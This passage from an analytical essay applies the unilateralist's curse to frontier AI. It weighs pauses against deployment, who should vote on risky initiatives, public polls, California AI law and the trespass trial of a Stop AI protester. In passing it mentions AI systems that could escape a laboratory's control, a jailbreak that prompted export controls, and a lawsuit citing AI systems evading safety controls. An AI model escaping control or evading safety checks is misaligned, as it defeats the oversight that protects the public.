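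Past halts have varied widely in length. The moratorium on recombinant DNA lasted about a year, while the American ban on strep A vaccine trials lasted decades.

Even a temporary halt can do more harm than good. If each period of waiting loses one unit of value and all the useful learning happens in the first, the gain from waiting is gone by the sixth. But Grace criticizes treating any nonzero force as if it were unlimited, and it would be a similar mistake to treat a small chance of a permanent ban as a certainty.

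### Is there only one chance to pause?

Another objection to halting AI now is that society may get only one chance to do it. Bostrom lists several ways this could happen. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to support another. If campaigners predict a disaster that doesn't arrive, fewer people may listen next time. Shulman also argued against a unilateral pause on the grounds that the time gained by pausing may be more useful later.

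In this argument, people can waste a pause by using it too soon. Suppose a pause now would reduce the risk by 1 percentage point, and a pause in three years would reduce it by 4. If only one pause is possible, people should pause now only if the later pause has less than a 25% chance of happening.

A late pause might achieve more because researchers could study the dangerous system itself. Bostrom expects very rapid safety progress in the first weeks or months after artificial general intelligence becomes possible, and fairly rapid progress for about another year. He therefore advises reaching that point quickly, and often favours pausing there for months or a few years. He also suggests that developers commit to a policy instead of a date, launching soon if the system keeps passing its tests and waiting if it keeps failing.

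But an early pause gives people more time to use what they learn. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) values a short pause partly by how much danger still lies ahead, weighted by how much of the new knowledge will still apply when that danger arrives. An early pause might therefore be justified if it leads to discoveries about AI systems in general rather than discoveries about one model, since those might be obsolete within a year.

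Elmore rejects the idea that there is only one chance to pause. She thinks pausing would become more popular as people became familiar with it, and that campaigners have to start asking now if they are ever to get a pause. The pauses of 2026, most of them partly lifted within weeks, give her some support, because OpenAI paused some of its training in August and was still willing to pause again in September. But the companies were deciding only about their own work, so these pauses are weak evidence about whether governments could agree twice to stop the whole industry.

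Public support might also grow without an early pause. In a summary of his views titled *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord expects the danger to become easier to see if progress is gradual, because people can observe what existing systems do instead of extrapolating. That would make an agreement between the United States and China more plausible. But if AI suddenly started improving itself rapidly, there might be little time between seeing the danger and losing the chance to act. People who expect such a jump have more reason to seek an early pause, even if it uses up some goodwill.

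### When does the asymmetry hold?

The original example assumes that a laboratory cannot limit the damage after deploying a harmful system. A laboratory that hosts its model might notice the problem and withdraw it. Let *h* be the damage from a harmful system before the laboratory stops it, plus any damage that continues afterwards. Deploying now then yields 9 − 0.1*h*, and waiting is better when 9*r* + *c* is less than 0.1*h*. With *c* = 1:

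| Damage from a harmful system despite any withdrawal (*h*) | Waiting is better if the chance of a permanent halt is below |
|---|---|
| 60 | 56% |
| 30 | 22% |
| 20 | 11% |
| 10 or less | Waiting is never better |

Waiting is easiest to justify before a laboratory releases weights, or before it hosts or even tests a system that could escape its control. In those cases the laboratory, rather than the critic, should hold back, as long as the halt has a credible end and people use the time to learn something. If a hosted model can do only modest damage before the laboratory turns it off, a critic who wants to stop it should explain why close monitoring would not be enough.

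The difference in reversibility counts against the critic when the halt is harder to reverse than the deployment, as might be true of a worldwide ban with no end date. It also stops being a reason to wait if a rival is almost certain to deploy the same system in the meantime. Even then, if the expected harm exceeds the expected benefit, abandoning the system may be better than deploying it or waiting.

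Both sides can make their actions easier to undo. A laboratory can host a model for a small group of customers before offering it to everyone, with staff monitoring it around the clock. Campaigners can ask for a ban that expires after a year unless legislators renew it, and specify test results that would end it sooner. If neither side is willing to do this, each is asking the other to trust its judgement on a decision that may be irreversible.

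## Whose judgement should settle the matter?

A laboratory and its critics could agree to defer to somebody and still disagree about whom. Each would probably choose people who already agree with it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest several rules for deferring, and the choice of rule affects who gets a say.

### Laws, votes and imagined votes

Agents can follow existing laws and customs, provided the curse would disappear if everyone did. Customs are sometimes enough. In the early 2000s, some people thought two published studies might help somebody make biological weapons. A group of scientific journals then agreed, though no law required it, to screen papers for information that is easy to misuse and to seek outside advice about publishing them.

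Where laws and customs don't help, agents can push for a majority vote among everyone who could undertake the initiative, and accept the result. A majority vote follows the middle opinion, so one overly optimistic voter has little effect on it.

If nobody can hold a vote, an agent can imagine one and act only if it expects a majority in favour. An agent that assumes everyone agrees with it will always expect to win, so this method restrains the most optimistic agent only if that agent realises how unusual its optimism is. AI laboratories should find that easier to realise than most agents do, because their leaders and researchers have publicly given very different estimates of the danger.

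### Who belongs in the electorate?

Only agents able to undertake the initiative take part in these votes, real or imagined. Bostrom and colleagues worry that this leaves out the people who would live with the result. Two of three agents could approve an initiative that affects millions of people, even if almost all of those people oppose it.

They also worry about people who could have acquired the means to act but did not because they thought the initiative was harmful. Suppose 100 organisations consider building a harmful system (*V* = −1), and only those that judge it beneficial buy the chips and hire the staff. With the usual errors, about 16 will do so. If only those 16 then vote, they will all vote to go ahead unless somebody has changed their mind, even though the other 84 were against it. If the system were good (*V* = +1), about 84 would acquire the means to build it, and their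 vote would be unanimous too. So nobody can tell from the result of such a vote whether the system is good.

There are also arguments for excluding some of those who can act. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that could each carry out a geoengineering project. Four agree to abide by a vote, while the fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the result. That nation would influence the others' decisions without giving up any freedom of its own. A laboratory that voted on a common pause while planning to ignore the outcome would do the same.

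A wider electorate may know too little. In the case of the airborne HIV strain, the experts can't ask the public whether to publish the discovery, because asking would reveal it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the experts imagine what a majority would want if it knew the facts. A laboratory with confidential test results could do the same, but it might assume that an informed public would agree with it. Showing the results to a few outsiders who have promised to keep them secret would be a better check.

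A large group of poorly informed people can judge more reliably than a few experts if they make different mistakes. Suppose members of the public judge a harmful system (*V* = −1) with errors five times as large as a developer's. Each is right only 58% of the time, but if their errors are independent, a majority of 201 such voters is wrong only about 1% of the time, compared with 3.1% for a majority of five developers.

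But voters follow much of the same news. If their errors have a correlation of just 0.1, an electorate of any size is wrong at least 26% of the time, compared with 15.9% for one developer deciding alone. So the public may not be a better judge of whether a model is dangerous, but it has a better claim to decide how much danger is acceptable, because that depends on people's values and the public bears the risk.

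### Ellsberg's choice

Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War, shows how much depends on who gets a vote. If he had deferred to an imagined vote among people with the same security clearance, most of whom presumably opposed a leak, he would have kept the papers secret. The American public and opponents of the war elsewhere might have voted differently, but they had not seen the papers and so could not leak them.

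Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a broader electorate may avoid the conclusion that Ellsberg should have kept quiet. They also warn that the principle of conformity can strengthen groups that are already powerful. If the bosses of a criminal cartel each deferred to the others instead of leaving when they had doubts, the cartel would last longer and everybody else would be worse off.

An employee at an AI laboratory who finds an alarming test result is in a similar position. Colleagues might well vote for silence, since many have a financial stake in the company and nearly all of OpenAI's staff supported Altman against the board in 2023. The people at risk might vote for disclosure, but if the result described a way to make a weapon, even a well-informed public might prefer secrecy.

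Widening the electorate also creates a loophole, because almost any dissident can think of some group that would approve. An activist can appeal to future generations, and a laboratory can appeal to the patients its system might cure. One safeguard is for people to name their electorate before they know how it would vote, and to accept the result even if it goes against them.

### How would each electorate vote on frontier AI?

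If only the laboratories voted, the result would depend heavily on what they were asked. Judging by their responses to Amodei's plan, they might support a common slowdown but reject any particular version of it.

Researchers inside the laboratories know the systems well but usually don't get to decide whether to deploy them. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 of them signed a letter warning of a "real risk" that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to understand or control them, according to IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'*. Because the signatories chose themselves, we can't infer from the letter what most researchers think. The December 2024 survey on extinction risk had a low response rate, so it may not represent most researchers' views either.

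For a survey report published in April 2025, the Pew Research Center asked 1,013 AI experts in the United States and 5,410 American adults what effect AI would have on the country over the next 20 years. Among the experts, 56% expected a positive effect, compared with 17% of the public. The two groups differed much less about regulation. When Pew asked whether they worried more about the government going too far or not far enough in regulating AI, 56% of the experts and 58% of the public chose "not far enough".

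Other polls asked the public to choose between speed and safety. In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. About 80% wanted to keep the rules, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, polled 2,000 American adults that autumn. In its poll, 64% said superhuman AI should never be built, or not until it was proven safe and controllable, while 5% favoured fast, unregulated development.

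Wording and method affect such results. In 2023, a YouGov poll found that 58% to 61% of American adults supported a pause on AI research, depending on the question's framing, but a replication by another group found 51%. An organiser of Stop AI, the group that blockaded OpenAI, admitted that ticking a box in a poll takes little commitment. Americans are only about 4% of the world's population.

States are the last candidates to consider. The United States and China have the most advanced AI industries, and the reactions to Amodei's plan suggest that neither would vote for a slowdown. The result could be different if every country had one vote, because nearly all of the United Nations' 193 members would be voting on systems they cannot build.

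The American public is therefore more cautious than its government, and a laboratory that proposed racing to superintelligence should expect to lose a hypothetical vote among American adults. But these polls didn't cover whether a company should release a particular model next month or whether protesters should be allowed to stop it, and someone who wants strict regulation may also want the police to remove a blockade.

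### Is a silent law a decision?

A laboratory may argue that society has already decided to allow frontier AI, because legislators could have banned it and have not. This argument is more convincing if the legislators knew about the danger, had the power to act and considered doing so.

In 2024, California's legislators passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have barred developers from releasing a large model if there was an unreasonable risk of it causing or enabling a catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The next year he signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, but they don't need permission to train or release a model. California has made a fairly deliberate choice to require openness but not approval, though a majority of its legislators had voted for a stricter bill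 and one person, the governor, blocked it. New York's governor signed a law similar to SB 53, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

The federal government has decided much less. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, and its parties were the president and six companies, so it is closer to a vote among those able to act than to a decision by the public. Connor Leahy, who runs the American branch of the campaign group ControlAI, briefs members of Congress about superintelligence. In Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, he says most of them had not heard of the issue before he spoke to them, and many are very concerned once they have. Leahy has an interest in portraying Congress as open to persuasion, but if he is roughly right, its silence is not a considered decision to let the laboratories go ahead.

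The government can act quickly. In June 2026, the Trump administration imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models that Anthropic had just released, and Anthropic shut off access to them. Techdirt reports that the trigger was a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and that Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had alerted the government. When officials leave a model alone, they may be content with it, or they may have missed a danger that no investor reported to them.

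Courts may yet find that existing law permits less than the labs assume. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued five frontier AI companies in San Francisco (*Irreplaceable Education Fund et al. v. Anthropic et al.*). According to Nagle (2026), in *Just the Docs*, the nonprofits want to freeze frontier development and cite the risks of cyberattacks and catastrophe. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds their evidence that AI systems have evaded safety controls credible but their claims about existential threats speculative.

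Even a deliberate decision to allow frontier AI would not remove the unilateralist's curse. If the law lets each of five laboratories decide for itself, all five can obey it and still release a harmful system (*V* = −1) 57.8% of the time. The law of trespass does restrain lone critics, so if both sides obey the law, critics can no longer block a system alone, but each laboratory can still deploy one.

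This is a good reason to change the law, but a much weaker reason to break it. If all critics who thought the law too permissive felt free to ignore it, the most pessimistic of them would decide for everyone.

### The trial of Wynd Kaufmyn

On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and sat down in front of it. Stop AI wants a permanent international ban on AI development and says it uses only nonviolent methods. OpenAI called the police, who told the protesters that they were on private property but could continue on the public sidewalk a few feet away. When they refused, the police cited them, and somebody cut the chain.

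One of them was Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught engineering at City College of San Francisco for 40 years and was the first member of Stop AI to stand trial in the city. The SF District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* lists four misdemeanour charges: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at the scene of a riot. She faced up to a year in jail.

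Stop AI wanted a trial. In October 2024 it announced that its members would repeatedly block OpenAI's gate until a court held them in custody, and would then plead necessity, a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. An organiser thought that if the defence succeeded, the group might be free to keep blocking the doors of AI companies.

When the trial began, it was still uncertain whether Kaufmyn could use the defence, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue it and had subpoenaed Altman to testify about the dangers of AI, but the court had quashed the subpoena in December.

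The defence called Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has warned about AI for many years. He argued that developers of increasingly capable AI should have to give rigorous safety guarantees. He thought it more unreasonable to let private companies create large risks for private gain than to protest as Kaufmyn had, though he didn't necessarily endorse chaining doors.

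In June 2026 the jury found Kaufmyn guilty on all four counts. She said the verdict surprised her, given Russell's testimony, and made her "disappointed in humans".

The jury apparently weighed the necessity defence. IBTimes UK reports that it rejected her argument that the blockade was necessary, and NDTV quotes David Krueger, an AI researcher who supports her, saying the same. Russell's testimony would also have had little relevance if the only question had been whether she blocked the door. But the District Attorney's announcement doesn't mention necessity, and the press reports don't give the judge's instructions, so the exact terms on which the jury considered it are unclear.

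According to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, Judge Michael Begert dismissed the count of interfering with a business. Mishaan said Begert did so because of First Amendment free speech concerns. Some later reports still list that count among the convictions. Begert sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, seven of which she had to serve, starting on 14 August. She also had to pay fines and fees or do 128 hours of community service, and to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Mishaan said they would challenge the stay-away order, though winning that challenge would not affect the conviction.

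### What Kaufmyn had to prove

California's standard jury instruction on necessity has six elements. The defendant must prove that each is more likely true than not.

| Element | Baseline it assumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil | The course already under way: what would have happened if she had stayed at home |
| She had no adequate legal alternative | The law: people should use lawful means first |
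| Her act did not create a greater danger than the one it avoided | The course already under way, with the harm on both sides counted |
| She actually believed the act was necessary | None: this concerns her sincerity |
| A reasonable person would have believed so too | None directly: the jury imagines an ordinary person's judgement |
| She did not substantially contribute to the emergency | The world without the system: who created the danger? |

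Kaufmyn could probably prove the last element easily, because she hadn't built the systems she feared. Only this element reflects the critics' usual view, that the developer disturbed a world that was managing without it. Her sincerity was hardly in doubt, since she was willing to go to jail.

The emergency was harder to prove. A blockade in February 2025 could prevent a catastrophe only if one was approaching, and most warnings about superintelligence concern a danger at an uncertain later date. In a call from jail, Kaufmyn told Democracy Now! that AI was already contributing to surveillance, suicides and mass shootings, as well as threatening to kill everyone. Harms already happening fit the word "emergency" better, but chaining one door would do little about them.

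The blockade had little effect, which matters under several of the elements. It took place on a Saturday, and OpenAI could keep training models without using the front door. Russell could persuade the jury that the danger was real, but a reasonable person would also have to believe that blocking the door was necessary to prevent it.

The hardest element for protesters to prove is usually the lack of an adequate legal alternative, and much depends on what "adequate" means. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a federal appeals court heard the case of protesters who had disrupted a tax office in Arizona over American involvement in El Salvador. It ruled that necessity can never excuse breaking one law to protest against a different law or policy, partly because protesters can always petition Congress. The ruling doesn't bind California's courts, but by its reasoning a lawful alternative can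 be adequate even if it will probably fail.

Kaufmyn had lawful alternatives, such as staying on the sidewalk, lobbying legislators or supporting a lawsuit like the one that the four nonprofits later filed. She might answer that these take years and that AI could kill everyone first. But anyone who is certain that disaster is near will find every lawful method too slow. If the defendant's own estimate decided the matter, this element would exclude hardly any sincere protester.

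If adequacy instead required a good chance of success, any group that had failed to persuade the public could claim it had no alternative left. Thousands of people fear AI as much as Kaufmyn does, and each would then have a legal excuse to obstruct a laboratory, which would recreate the spoiler case. Much like the principle of conformity, a strict reading of "adequate" prevents this by making critics put their case to other people before they act.

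By default, the law requires an excuse for blocking a door but not for training a frontier model. OpenAI therefore never had to pass a similar test before training a model. It didn't have to prove that a reasonable person would think the training necessary, or that it had no safer way to get the same benefits.

California's courts have rejected necessity in other protest cases. Duane Morris' *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case* describes a defendant who had obtained opinions from a law professor and a former prosecutor that his planned action was lawful. The court rejected his necessity defence, but held that he should have been allowed to argue that he had honestly believed necessity would protect him. A mistake about the law can show that somebody lacked the specific intent some crimes require. Those crimes include trespassing with intent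 to interfere with a business, one of Kaufmyn's convictions. Such a defence would depend on what the protester believed about the law, so a jury could accept it without deciding whether AI is dangerous.

### Did the jury decide who acted alone?

A criminal jury in California has to be unanimous, so any one of the 12 jurors could have prevented a guilty verdict. If each juror had an independent 10% chance of accepting the necessity defence, all 12 would reject it only 28% of the time. But jurors talk to each other, and some who disagree give way, so the verdict is weaker evidence than it would be if they had decided independently. Even so, the verdict makes it unlikely that San Franciscans would widely accept the defence for a blockade of this kind.

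But jurors don't give reasons for a guilty verdict. Some may have thought the danger remote, while others may have shared Kaufmyn's fears but thought she should have moved to the sidewalk. The second view would fit the polls, in which most Americans want stricter rules for AI.

The verdict does establish that Kaufmyn acted without legal authority. She and the other protesters acted unilaterally in the sense that they did not wait for others to agree. But for the unilateralist's curse to apply, they would have needed the power to settle whether OpenAI built its next model, and they did not have it. The police ended the blockade, and OpenAI carried on.

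The jury didn't have to decide whether OpenAI was also acting unilaterally, because OpenAI was not on trial for building AI. Russell also testified in Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. ABC News reports that the judge in that case warned lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by the technology's dangers. Neither trial was meant to decide whether a laboratory may impose those dangers on the public.

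A court might consider that question in the nonprofits' lawsuit, and a legislature could answer it directly. Before she was sentenced, Kaufmyn and her fellow organisers had already begun moving their protests from OpenAI to San Francisco's City Hall. She said legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies".
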